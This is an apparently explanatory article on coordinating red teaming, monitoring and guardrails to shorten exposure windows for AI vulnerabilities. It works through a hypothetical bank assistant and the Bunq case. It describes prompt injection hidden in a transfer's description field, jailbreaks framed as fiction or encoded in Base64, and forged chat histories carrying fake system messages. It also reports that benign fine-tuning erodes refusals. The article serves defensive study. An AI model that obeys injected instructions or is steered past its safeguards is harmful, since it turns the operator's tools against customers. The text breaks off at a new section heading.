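# Coordinating red-teaming, monitoring and enforcement tools to fix AI vulnerabilities faster

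## AI vulnerabilities and the tools that find, watch for and block them

An AI vulnerability is a weakness in an AI model, its safeguards or the software around it that lets someone, or the model itself, cause a result the operator forbids. Organisations that build or run AI systems defend them with three kinds of tool. Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find vulnerabilities. Monitoring means collecting and reviewing records of live use to detect attacks, failures and misbehaviour. Enforcement means automatically blocking or limiting inputs, outputs, tool use or access according to a policy. Separate teams often run these tools, and a vulnerability found by one team can stay open because the team able to fix it does not know about it or knows too little to act. Coordinating the tools is meant to shorten the exposure window, which is the time from when a vulnerability can first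 be exploited until an effective remedy is in place everywhere.

Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security, where red teams and incident responders have decades of practice. Work on AI vulnerabilities is newer; the term "prompt injection", for one of the best-known weaknesses of language models, dates only from 2022.

### Four weaknesses in a bank's assistant

A hypothetical bank adds a customer-service assistant to its mobile app. The bank licenses the underlying large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, from an outside developer. The bank's engineers have written standing instructions for the model (the system prompt) and connected it to software that looks up accounts and transactions. They have also added a guardrail, an enforcement tool that screens the main model's inputs and outputs and is often a small classifier model.

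If a customer asks this assistant how to get a forged payslip past the bank's loan checks, it will probably refuse. It may answer if he presents the same request as dialogue for a crime novel or encodes it in a format such as Base64. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material a model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a demonstration on a real bank's assistant. Vissers and Van hamme transferred €0.02 to a target account and wrote their instructions in the transfer's description field. When the account holder asked the assistant for recent transactions, the model received the description with the rest of the data and produced, inside the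 bank's own app, a convincing request to log in again. Bunq had guardrails, but the text looked harmless on its own. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, which sells security for AI agents and so gains when guardrails look inadequate. They report that Bunq's later changes resolved the problem.

The damage from either attack depends on what the assistant has permission to do. The invented bank's assistant only needs to read accounts, so its permissions are excessive if the engineers also let it change them. *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes a banking chatbot that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, attacked before launch. The app sent the chat history back to the server in a form the user could edit, so Mandiant's team was able to insert fake system messages. The model treated them as genuine, which let the team make unauthorised changes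 to accounts.

The fourth weakness can arise without an attacker, as when a customer asks whether to buy a certain fund and the assistant recommends it, although financial rules restrict such advice. Most general guardrails were trained to recognise violence, hate and crime, and a polite question about a fund resembles none of these. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at Bloomberg of four open guardrail models on 10,400 inputs from red-teaming exercises on financial question-answering systems. Annotators had labelled 5,898 of the inputs unsafe. In their default settings, the guardrails caught between 7 and 22 per cent of the unsafe inputs. Three of the four caught 5 per cent or less of the unsafe requests for financial advice and similar help with transactions.

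### Finding, watching and blocking

A red team starts with a working copy of the assistant, a statement of what the bank forbids and a stock of known attacks, which it adapts to the bank's business. OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a non-profit software-security body, recommends testing the same model version, prompts, permissions and configuration that customers use. The attacks should pass through the whole application, including the guardrail that might stop them. The red team produces findings, which are recorded reports that a vulnerability exists, with any supporting evidence. OWASP asks for the steps that reproduce the failure and how often it recurs.

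Red teaming misses vulnerabilities that the team did not test for. A model that resists an attack in the first message of a conversation may fail by the tenth, so tests that use only single questions do not cover long conversations. OWASP therefore wants testers to list untested areas as findings.

The people who do this work come from either AI red teaming or conventional security testing. AI developers keep AI red teams, while a bank is more likely to have or hire conventional testers. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about conventional red teaming. None of the conventional papers described an attack on an AI component, while the AI papers left out stages such as scanning the surrounding software. Mandiant's chatbot test required both skills. Besides the forged history, the team found an exposed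 interface open to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text supplied as data runs as a database command. They used it to take control of the database server.

Monitoring tools examine records of live use, which cover customers' messages, the model's replies and its calls to the account software, including failed calls. They raise alerts, and investigators can later use the records to trace what happened. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends watching failed calls especially, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works and leaves failures behind. Monitoring may miss an attack that resembles ordinary use, and it cannot detect events that were never recorded. Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, does not record prompts and replies by default,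 according to AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads*. Without those records, responders to a break-in could not see what the intruder asked or what the model answered. A bank may still hesitate to turn recording on, because customers type private information into chats and the bank would have to protect the logs.

Security monitoring is usually the job of a security operations centre (SOC), an in-house or outsourced team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and begins the response. The product team often keeps its own records of the assistant's quality. Unless someone connects these to the SOC's records, the SOC's analysts may see a burst of database queries without the conversation that caused it. Partly for this reason, Daniels and Muneer advise sending application logs to the central security monitoring.

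Enforcement is faster and narrower. A guardrail checks a message or reply and returns a verdict of pass or block, often with a category. Engineers on the product normally run it, using rules from compliance or policy staff. It can miss harms outside its categories and, as at Bunq, text that becomes dangerous only in combination with other data. Making it stricter can also cause more false alarms. When Gehrmann and colleagues rewrote several guardrails' instructions to cover financial risks, ShieldGemma caught 73 per cent of the inputs in the advice category, up from almost none, but it also flagged a third of 649 ordinary business questions. Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is troublesome where attacks are rare. If one query in ten thousand is malicious, the guardrail blocks about a hundred legitimate queries for each malicious one it stops.

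Other enforcement tools work without classifying text. For example, a permission check in the account software can block every request to change an address, regardless of the model's input. A system prompt instruction never to change addresses gives much weaker protection because an injected instruction can override it, and OWASP does not count such a system prompt instruction as an enforced control.

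### Incidents, and what can be done about them

A vulnerability exists whether or not anyone knows of it. Mandiant's chatbot was vulnerable from the day its programmers let users edit the history, and the vulnerability became a finding when the testers wrote it up. If a criminal had used the same trick on a live account, the bank would have had an incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US standards agency NIST, defines an incident as anything that actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that violates or threatens to violate law or security policy. The fund recommendation leaked no data and caused no system failure, so it counts as an incident only if it falls under the law or policy part of that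 definition. Compliance staff are better placed than SOC analysts to judge that.

Incident response means confirming, containing, repairing and learning from a security event. NIST's 2012 guide described it as a cycle of preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. In the 2025 version, Nelson and colleagues divide the response into Detect, Respond and Recover, and treat preparation as part of everyday risk management. They say they made the change because incidents that once took a day or two to clear up now often take weeks or months. They want lessons shared as soon as they are learned, not held for the final review. Incident handlers investigate, but senior management may decide whether to shut down a critical service, and lawyers and the owners of the affected systems are also involved.

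For AI systems, AWS adds several questions to the usual list: whether anyone altered the model, the guardrail or the documents the model draws on, what prompts came in, and what the application could do on a user's behalf. In its worked example, an intruder with stolen credentials removes the guardrails and plants false data in the assistant's document store, so an investigator who looked only at the chat would miss most of the attack.

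A mitigation is any change that makes a vulnerability harder to exploit or less harmful. A fix is a mitigation that removes the cause, and containment is a temporary mitigation used until a fix is ready. If the invented bank suffered the two-cent attack, its staff could contain it within minutes by switching off transaction summaries. Blocking web links in the assistant's replies would be a mitigation, since a phishing message without a link does less harm. The server can fix the forged chat history vulnerability by attaching a cryptographic signature to each conversation and rejecting any altered history, but nobody has an equivalent fix for instructions hidden in a transaction description.

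### Why ordinary patching fits badly

Normally, when someone reports a software bug, the vendor reproduces it, a programmer changes the code, and users install the patch, which removes the bug from their machines. This routine relies on a clear difference between a system that has the flaw and one that does not. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, notes that AI models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, which makes it hard to apply the disclosure procedures that software security has developed over thirty years.

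Much of the difficulty comes from chance, because the same attack on the same model can fail many times and then succeed. Suppose an attack works once in a hundred tries on average, with each try independent of the others. If a change to the system had no effect, a tester who repeated the attack a hundred times would still have a 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent, chance of seeing no successes. Bringing that chance below 5 per cent takes about 300 tries. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts on the unrepaired system has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Calling a vulnerability "fixed" is therefore a claim about how often the attack succeeds, and OWASP cautions against dismissing a severe failure merely because it is rare.

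Rewording causes more trouble. Programmers closed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep data separate from commands so that the database never runs data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives both instructions and data as text to continue. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of the same kind, and warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because attackers can rephrase an attack in infinitely many ways. He advises limiting what the model can do and assuming that an attacker may gain every power the model has. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording the technique as a class of vulnerability and each working version as a separate instance. A bank can then close an instance without claiming to have closed the class.

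Conventional software also has cases like this. Sinha and colleagues point to Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors with no general cure, which the industry handles by patching particular exploits and making attacks harder. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, it is still an open question whether AI vulnerabilities differ in kind from software flaws. In practice, people who repair AI systems routinely face flaws with no general cure, which are exceptional in conventional software, and Microsoft recommends repeated "break-fix" cycles, rounds of red teaming followed by mitigation, continuing indefinitely.

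Later training can also undo a repair. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) retrained eight open chat models on only harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least ten percentage points. One Llama model refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after training on 1,600 examples of everyday instructions, it began its answer with a plan for the robbery. The same amount of training on mathematics word problems left the refusal intact. Runs that differed only in their random seed could end up 26 points apart. A bank that retrains its assistant on new chat transcripts therefore cannot rely on last quarter's test results, even if the training procedure has not changed. Even brief retraining can weaken safeguards. *When Safety Routing Breaks*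 (2026) cites earlier work in which the rise in successful attacks levelled off after as few as 100 examples.

*JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that developers' own new releases were generally harder to jailbreak than their older ones. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, found an exception by using an evolutionary search to generate attacks against four generations of Google's Gemma models. The attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time against Gemma 2, 34 per cent against Gemma 3 and 12 per cent against Gemma 4. These figures are only indicative because each model had just three runs, but Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run. Attacks generated against the other generations worked on Gemma 3 only about 5 to 7 per cent of the time, so a team that retested Gemma 3 with only its old attacks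 would have missed most of the new weakness.

Adding new documents to the collection an assistant searches can change its behavior, even without retraining. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating both retraining and new documents as security events and checking each time that the existing protections still work.

Developers must also decide where to make the repair. Sometimes an ordinary patch will do, as in Microsoft's example of an AI video service left open to attack by an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a video-processing program. The weakness behind the two-cent transfer could be addressed in several places. The model's developer could train it to give less weight to instructions inside data. The bank's engineers could update the guardrail, withdraw permissions the assistant does not need, or change the application so that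 it leaves out the description field unless a question requires it. Gehrmann and colleagues observe that guardrails and limits on data access may be easier to arrange than changes to the model, especially when an outside vendor supplies it. But the same weakness may then remain in every other product that uses the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for coordinated disclosure because failures can carry over from one system to another and several parties may each control part of the fix.

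## The exposure window and how it is measured

For a vulnerability in the invented bank's assistant, the exposure window opens at launch, or later if a retrained model or a new document introduces the vulnerability, and it closes when an effective mitigation is in place everywhere. The known window is the part that begins when someone in the responsible organisation learns of the vulnerability, even if that person cannot fix it. If a red teamer writes up a jailbreak on Monday and the engineer who maintains the guardrail hears about it a week later, the known window is already a week long. Better testing and monitoring can lead to earlier discovery, and coordination between teams mostly affects what happens after discovery.

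### Origins in software security

Schneier (2000) used the term "window of exposure" in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, for the time until a vendor has patched a vulnerability and users have installed the patch. He divided it into five phases. In the first, nobody knows of the vulnerability, and in the second, a few people do. The third begins when someone announces it, the fourth when someone publishes a tool that automates the attack, and the fifth when the vendor issues a patch. The danger then falls as people install the patch, but it never reaches zero because some people never install it.

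The exposure window can be measured by its length or by the area under a plot of danger against time. Schneier wanted to make that area as small as possible. He thought neither secrecy to keep attackers ignorant nor publicity to push vendors to patch sooner worked reliably. He argued instead for detecting attacks in progress and responding to them, a service his own company sold.

Three months later, *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) compared a similar model with reports of computer break-ins sent to the CERT Coordination Center. In its life cycle, a vulnerability passes through birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting (when someone automates the attack) and death, though the order can vary after disclosure. The paper treats a vulnerability as existing only once the product is in use, so flaws caught in internal testing do not count.

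The study covered the three vulnerabilities with the most incidents between 1996 and 1999. One was in phf, a directory-lookup program that came with two popular web servers. Its discoverer published the flaw in February 1996, and advisories explaining the fix followed within weeks. An attack script appeared in June, and intrusions climbed from August and continued until November 1998. Intrusions through BIND, software that translates internet names into addresses, lasted about six months. In all three cases, a patch existed at least a month before victims reported intrusions. Sites reported incidents voluntarily, so the totals are unreliable, but the order of events is fairly clear. Most of the recorded damage happened after a fix existed and before everyone had installed it, which is a good reason to count the window as open until the mitigation is in place everywhere.

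### Working time and waiting time

The known window has six stages. Triage establishes how serious a finding is and who should handle it. Confirmation reproduces the failure. Engineers then build a mitigation, test that it stops the attack without blocking ordinary customers, and release it. Verification repeats the attack against the live system. Each stage can include working time, when someone is working on the finding, and waiting time, when it sits in a queue.

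Suppose the bank launches its assistant on day 0, and on day 10 a red teamer gets it to recommend a particular fund. The finding waits four days for triage, which itself takes minutes. Confirming the finding takes a day. The engineers then wait six days for the policy team to decide what counts as advice rather than general information. They need two days to build and test a new rule, wait three days for the next scheduled release, and spend one day verifying the result.

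| Stage | Days waiting | Days working | Finished on day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Confirmation | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Building and testing | 6 | 2 | 23 |
| Release | 3 | 0 | 26 |
| Verification | 0 | 1 | 27 |
| Total | 13 | 4 | |

The known window is 17 days, and 13 of them are waiting time. Doubling the engineers' building speed, perhaps with an AI coding agent, would shorten the window by one day, while halving the wait for the policy team would shorten it by three. The window includes the day of verification because the bank cannot know before then whether its rule works. If the repeat attack succeeds, the window is still open and the finding goes back to the engineers.

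A real incident followed a similar pattern. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports a talk by Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, about an attack on a Dutch vulnerability-disclosure institute in September 2026. AI agents carried out the later steps of the attack on their own. The defenders detected the attack after 19 minutes, began to respond 19 hours later, and needed another nine hours to contain it. The delay between detection and response made up about two-thirds of the total time, while instant detection would have saved only 19 minutes. That delay might have happened because an alert was lost or because nobody was on duty overnight, and the two problems have different remedies.

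### From time to harm

Length alone is a poor guide to damage, since a vulnerability that nobody attacks can stay open for months at little cost. Schneier's area can be written as an integral over the exposure window:

*H* = ∫ *a*(*t*) × *h*(*t*) × *u*(*t*) d*t*

Here *H* is the expected harm, *a*(*t*) is the number of attacks per day at time *t*, *h*(*t*) is the average harm done by an attack that gets through, and *u*(*t*) is the fraction of attacks that the defences fail to block.

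If the bank faces 20 attacks a day, each costing £50, and blocks none of them, it loses £1,000 a day, or £17,000 over the 17-day known window. Building the rule twice as fast saves £1,000. A stopgap that blocks 80 per cent of attacks from day 11 cuts the total loss to £4,200, even if the full repair arrives no sooner.

The attack rate is rarely constant. Most of the phf intrusions that Arbaugh and colleagues counted came after someone had scripted the attack. Suppose the bank sees two attacks a day until day 20, when someone posts the method online, and 50 a day after that. The known window then contains 370 attacks, 50 of them on the last day. Finishing a day sooner shortens the window by 6 per cent but prevents about 14 per cent of the attacks, because the day saved is one with 50 attacks. A finding that is likely to become public soon should therefore be higher in the queue.

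The formula's inputs are hard to estimate. Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues (2000) found in *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations* that one equation fitted the growth in reported incidents for all three of the CERT vulnerabilities, which suggests that attack rates can be somewhat predictable. But a bank can count only the attacks it notices, and it may not know what fraction it missed. The integral also adds up harms as if they were independent. This is reasonable for small frauds but wrong for thefts of a customer database, because the second theft adds much less harm than the first.

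### Backlogs

Waiting times depend on how many findings the same people have to handle. By Little's law, a theorem of queueing theory, *L* = λ*W*, where *L* is the average number of items in a system, λ is the average number arriving per unit of time, and *W* is the average time each item spends there. If the bank receives six findings a month and each stays open for half a month, it has three open findings on average. The law also applies to a single stage, so a policy team that receives six requests a month and takes six days to reach each one has about 1.2 requests waiting at any time.

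The law holds for long-run averages in a stable system, meaning one that clears findings as fast as they arrive. If six findings arrive each month and the bank can handle only four, the backlog grows by two a month. After a year, 24 findings are open and a new one waits six months for its turn. After two years, a new one waits a year. The delay has no long-run average in this case, because the backlog keeps growing until the bank adds capacity, fewer findings arrive, or people start closing tickets without repairing anything.

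Queues also form below capacity. Suppose findings arrive at random, the work on each varies randomly in length, and a team handles one at a time. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(μ − λ) months, where μ is the number of findings the team can complete per month and λ is the number that arrive. With a capacity of four and three arrivals a month, a finding takes one month on average, although the work itself takes about a week. At 3.6 arrivals a month, the team is busy 90 per cent of the time and the average rises to two and a half months. A policy team that busy may look efficient to its manager while adding more delay than any other stage.

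More red teaming can therefore lengthen the known window. If the bank buys a tool that doubles its findings but changes nothing else, it learns of vulnerabilities earlier and then takes longer to deal with each one. False reports make this worse because they use up triage time. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, November 2026), a review of what AI can do in vulnerability research, notes that only about 5 per cent of the reports sent to the open-source project curl in 2025 were valid. curl has since ended its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reports, and the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites that closure as a case of demand exceeding the capacity to repair.

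Lbath and colleagues also compared programmes that find flaws in other people's software. Within 90 days, maintainers fixed 71 per cent of the bugs from OSS-Fuzz, an automated tester built into projects' own workflow, and 26 per cent of those from syzbot, which sends Linux kernel reports in bulk. Of 3,216 reports Anthropic had sent directly to maintainers, 165 had fixes by November 2026. The comparison is rough because the programmes' reports differ in severity and validity, and because Anthropic's figure has no fixed follow-up period and so includes reports maintainers had had little time to handle.

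### What the usual measures miss

Security teams commonly track mean time to detect, the average time from the start of an attack to when someone notices it. Mean time to remediate is the average time from learning of a vulnerability to closing it. Many teams also report the share of vulnerabilities they close by a deadline, such as 30 days.

All of these measures depend on when the clock starts. In the bank's example, the red team would report 17 days. The security team, whose ticket opened at triage on day 14, would report 13. The engineers, who could not start until the policy decision on day 21, would report six. Each figure is accurate, but a manager who saw only the engineers' figure would miss the first 11 days. Mean time to detect also leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed. Lbath and colleagues cite an older study of zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws before they are publicly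 disclosed. Those attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

Averages also hide slow cases. Suppose the bank closes nine of ten findings in two days each and leaves the tenth open. Its mean time to remediate is two days, because an open finding has no closing date to include. If the team finally closes the tenth after 100 days, the mean jumps to 11.8 days, so the measure gets worse just when the team does the overdue work. The median stays at two days throughout. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the intruders Google's Mandiant investigated in 2025 had spent a median of 14 days inside a network before detection, but the median for espionage cases was 122 days. Means and medians are also easy to confuse. Verizon, the telecoms company, published a median of 43 days, which the Center for Internet Security gives as a mean.

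That figure comes from Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which covers more than 13,000 organisations. The report tracks flaws in a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, the median time to fully patch such a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in the 2026 report. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), written for Qualys, a security vendor that supplied patching data to Verizon, puts the median time from detection to closure at nine days, unchanged. The most likely explanation is that Qualys timed each flaw on each machine, while Verizon measured the time until an organisation had patched its last machine. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine, so Verizon's figure is closer to the exposure window.

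Qualys's data also show that the percentage of cases still open can fall while the number grows. In 2025, 35 per cent of cases were still open 28 days after the flaw entered the catalogue. That was up from 27 per cent in 2024, but Abbasi's totals imply that the share was about 45 per cent at the start of the four-year period. Over those four years, the number of cases still open at day 28 rose from 31 million to 184 million because total cases rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million.

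Verizon suggested that these data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process that depends on human triage and approval. Abbasi concludes that extra staff and tools cannot close the gap and that organisations need automated remediation, an approach Qualys promotes. The totals support a weaker conclusion, that defenders' capacity was rising quickly but not quickly enough. Between 2024 and 2025 the load grew by 78 per cent, while the number of cases closed within 28 days grew by roughly 59 per cent. Some of the growth may have come from Qualys scanning more machines.

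Closing a ticket does not prove that the vulnerability is gone. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7 per cent of which failed to remove the flaw completely. Lojo (2026), in *AI Could Find Flaws Faster Than IT Can Patch in 2027*, recommends verifying fixes before closing tickets. An attack on an AI system can fail once by chance and still work when repeated or reworded, so one failed attempt proves little. A team with a 30-day target still has an incentive to close the ticket after that one test, which improves its figures but can leave the exposure window open.

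In Coker's report, O'Brien advises measuring mean time to mitigate instead of mean time to patch. This fits the exposure window better because a good stopgap reduces harm before a patch exists, but someone still has to test the stopgap. An average time to resolution also leaves out findings that are still unresolved. Verizon's survival curve includes them by plotting the share of all cases still open after each week. A bank with only a few dozen findings could get much the same benefit from a list of open findings sorted by age.

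### How fast attackers and defenders now move

The available figures on speed, including those from Verizon and Qualys, measure how long people take to patch ordinary software, such as browsers and servers, not how long they take to fix jailbreaks or prompt injections. A bank that runs one central copy of its AI assistant may release a change faster than an office can update thousands of laptops, but it may need longer to verify that the change worked.

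Finding flaws has become much easier. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new entries in the main public list of software vulnerabilities between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Few entries name the tool that found the flaw, so AI's share of the increase is uncertain. By late 2025 AI agents had found, confirmed and patched real vulnerabilities without human help.

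Vendors' repair times have changed little since 2016. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors and gives them 120 days to act. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter's median was 148 days, but it covers only 28 fixed cases. The yearly medians are just under the deadline, which suggests that many vendors work to it. If so, faster tools for writing patches may change little. Google's Chrome team was quicker in 2026, with a median of 36 to 45 days for outside reports and 16 to 26 days for those that named an AI system as the finder.

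After a vendor releases a patch, users still have to install it. Organisations in Verizon's study fully dealt with only 26 per cent of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, CyberScoop reports. The median organisation had 16 of them to patch, up from 11.

The evidence on how quickly attackers act is mixed. Google's researchers measure the average time from a patch's release to the first known attack. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, this average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that attacks began, on average, before the patch was released, and Kutscher concludes that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before patches are available. The mean alone cannot establish that. If attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the patch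 and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean would also be −7 days, even though nine of the ten patches were released before the attacks.

Lbath and colleagues instead measured the time from a flaw's public record to its entry in the US catalogue, and found no acceleration. For flaws that entered within 90 days of their record, the median was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24 and 30 per cent entered on or before the day of the record, again with no trend. The catalogue includes only attacks that someone noticed and the agency could confirm, so the first attack may have come earlier. Public attack code appeared a median of five days after the record in 2026, compared with one to two days in 2020 to 2025.

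Other estimates are more alarming. The Zero Day Clock, an online tracker, puts the average time from disclosure to exploitation at one week in 2025 and one day in 2026, and predicts one minute for 2027. Coker reports that attacks on PHP2Shell, a flaw in the PHP programming language disclosed in October 2026, began 19 minutes after publication, and that Amazon had detected an attempt four days before publication. The one-minute figure is an extrapolation and PHP2Shell is a single case, but laboratory results suggest attacks this fast could become common. Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview wrote working attacks on browser engines within hours of seeing the public patches. GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases from information that was public when each release came out.

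Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for why the public records have not followed. Defenders may have handled many more findings without slowing down, or attackers may not yet be using these models widely, or not in ways that the catalogues capture. If the second explanation is right, defenders' current pace has not yet been tested against the attacks that the laboratory results show are possible.

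## Shared context, and whether its absence causes delay

Most of the 17-day known window in the bank's fund example was waiting time. Companies that sell AI security products often blame such delays on tools that do not share what they record. In *The Missing Layer in AI Security*, Ganesh (2025) says that most AI security programmes concentrate on either testing or live protection, and he calls this fragmented approach increasingly dangerous. He heads product marketing at WitnessAI, which sells a platform combining a red-teaming tool with a guardrail whose rules update automatically when the tool finds a vulnerability. He gives no measurements. Anyone testing the claim must first specify what the tools should share.

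### What a shared record contains

Shared context consists of the facts about a finding that each tool and team needs in order to act, held where all of them can use them. For an AI vulnerability, those facts are:

- the attack in a form that someone else can run, with its success rate and a description of what success looks like
- the model version, system prompt and connected tools with which it worked
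- the class of attack, such as prompt injection through retrieved data
- the systems that have the weakness
- evidence that attackers are already using it, or the result of a search that found none
- the guardrail's current coverage, meaning which text it checks and whether it catches this attack
- the severity, with reasons
- the owner, meaning the person responsible for the mitigation
- the status, including any change already made and the result of retesting

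Some of these facts are available only if the bank's systems recorded them at the time. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises organisations to log prompts, the system prompt version, the documents the model retrieved, every tool call with its parameters, and any change to the guardrails. It also recommends correlation IDs, labels that different systems attach to the same session so an investigator can match their records.

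### One finding in three tools

Suppose a red teamer at the invented bank repeats the two-cent attack, hiding instructions in a transfer's description field so that the assistant displays a false login request. The attack works in 6 of 50 tries. She files a ticket with a title, a screenshot and a rating of "high". Her testing tool stores the exact text, the success rate and the model and system prompt versions, but neither the guardrail engineer nor the SOC has an account.

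The engineer retypes the text from the screenshot and tries it ten times on a test copy, which runs a newer system prompt. The attack never works, so he closes his ticket as "could not reproduce". Even with the right configuration, all ten tries would fail about 28 per cent of the time. The red teamer's ticket still has the status "sent". When she notices that he has closed his, she sends the missing details, and he reproduces the attack on day 3.

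The SOC now has to find out whether criminals are using the attack. The ticket doesn't include the class of attack, so the analyst assumes it is ordinary phishing and searches the email logs. After talking to the red teamer, she searches transfer descriptions instead, finds nine similar transfers and raises the severity to critical on day 5. A colleague had dismissed an alert about those transfers a week before the test because nobody had told the SOC that the assistant reads descriptions. If he had known, the bank might have discovered the vulnerability a week earlier.

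The engineer assumes the repair is his job until he checks the guardrail's settings. The guardrail screens customers' messages and the assistant's replies, but not the transaction data where the instructions are hidden. He needs two more days to find the team that maintains the transaction lookup. Nobody thinks to test the bank's small-business app, which uses the same lookup.

The lookup team proposes leaving out the description field. Some customers need it to identify payments, so the head of payments has to agree, which takes two days. Building, testing, releasing and verifying the change takes another two days.

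With a shared record, the testing tool would save the attack and its configuration under a finding number that everyone could open. The engineer could rerun the attack, and the SOC could search for its text. An inventory of the bank's systems would list the guardrail's coverage, the lookup's owner and the second app.

| Step | Facts rebuilt without a shared record | Days with separate tools | Days with a shared record |
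|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the attack | Attack text, success rate, configuration, status | 3 | 0.25 |
| Checking for live attacks | Class of attack, evidence of exploitation, severity | 2 | 0.25 |
| Finding the right team | Guardrail coverage, owner (affected systems missed) | 2 | 0 |
| Waiting for approval | None | 2 | 2 |
| Building, testing, release and verification | None | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 11 | 4.5 |

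The numbers are invented, and they favour the shared record because they assume someone has kept the inventory up to date. They also depend on the type of finding. In the fund example, the longest wait was six days for the policy team to decide what counts as advice, and more test data would not have settled that question.

### Data, context and authority

Shared context includes the connections between records and enough explanation for someone outside the original team to use them. If the bank had only sent all three tools' logs to one database, it would have had shared data, but an analyst would still have had to work out that the nine transfers and the red teamer's attack were connected. Shared context does not include authority to act, so everyone at the bank could have read a complete record on the first afternoon and still have had to wait for the head of payments.

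Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022), in *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, describe a case where both context and authority were missing. They studied an Australian state health agency and the contractor that patched its 1,500 servers. In June 2018 the contractor reported that some servers needed a newer version of Internet Explorer, a job planned for one week. The two organisations' shared spreadsheet shows a price quote awaiting approval in September. In mid-October someone still had to confirm the approval, and the contractor still had to list the affected servers. The task closed the following May, nearly 11 months after it began.

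### Evidence lost to privacy rules

Organisations may lack evidence to share because they chose not to keep it. Microsoft notes in its advice on responding to AI incidents that developers often build AI systems with minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs. These defaults protect users but leave investigators with less evidence of how an attack worked, which data it reached and what users saw. Microsoft recommends reconciling privacy with the needs of investigators before an incident happens.

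The bank could run into this problem in two ways. If it deletes chats after 30 days and the vulnerability has existed for six months, the SOC cannot tell whether customers saw false login requests in the first five months. If it masks transaction descriptions in its logs because customers sometimes write names or medical details there, it would also remove the attacker's instructions.

When a prompt is too sensitive to store in full, the Isle of Man centre suggests either redacting the sensitive parts or keeping a hash, a short code calculated from the text, along with the time, user and model. Identical texts produce identical hashes, so the bank could check whether anyone had sent a known attack word for word. But changing a single character produces an unrelated hash, so the bank couldn't use this method to find reworded attacks.

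If the shared record contains customers' chats, every engineer who opens it can read them. The bank could put only the red team's attack text, session numbers and counts in the shared record, and keep the conversations in a restricted log. Investigators would then have to request access, which would slow the investigation but protect the privacy of customers whose chats turn out to be irrelevant.

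### The argument in four premises

The case for joining the tools' records rests on four premises:

1. Each tool holds facts that people using the other tools need.
2. When the tools do not share those facts, people must request them, rebuild them or carry on without noticing that they are missing.
3. Requesting and rebuilding facts takes up a large part of the known window.
4. Joining the records saves more time than it adds.

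Together they imply that joining the records shortens the known window. But even if a bank's teams lack one another's facts, joining the tools might gain it little, for example if an engineer can rebuild the facts in an hour but then isn't free to work on the finding for three weeks.

### Missing facts and the work of rebuilding them

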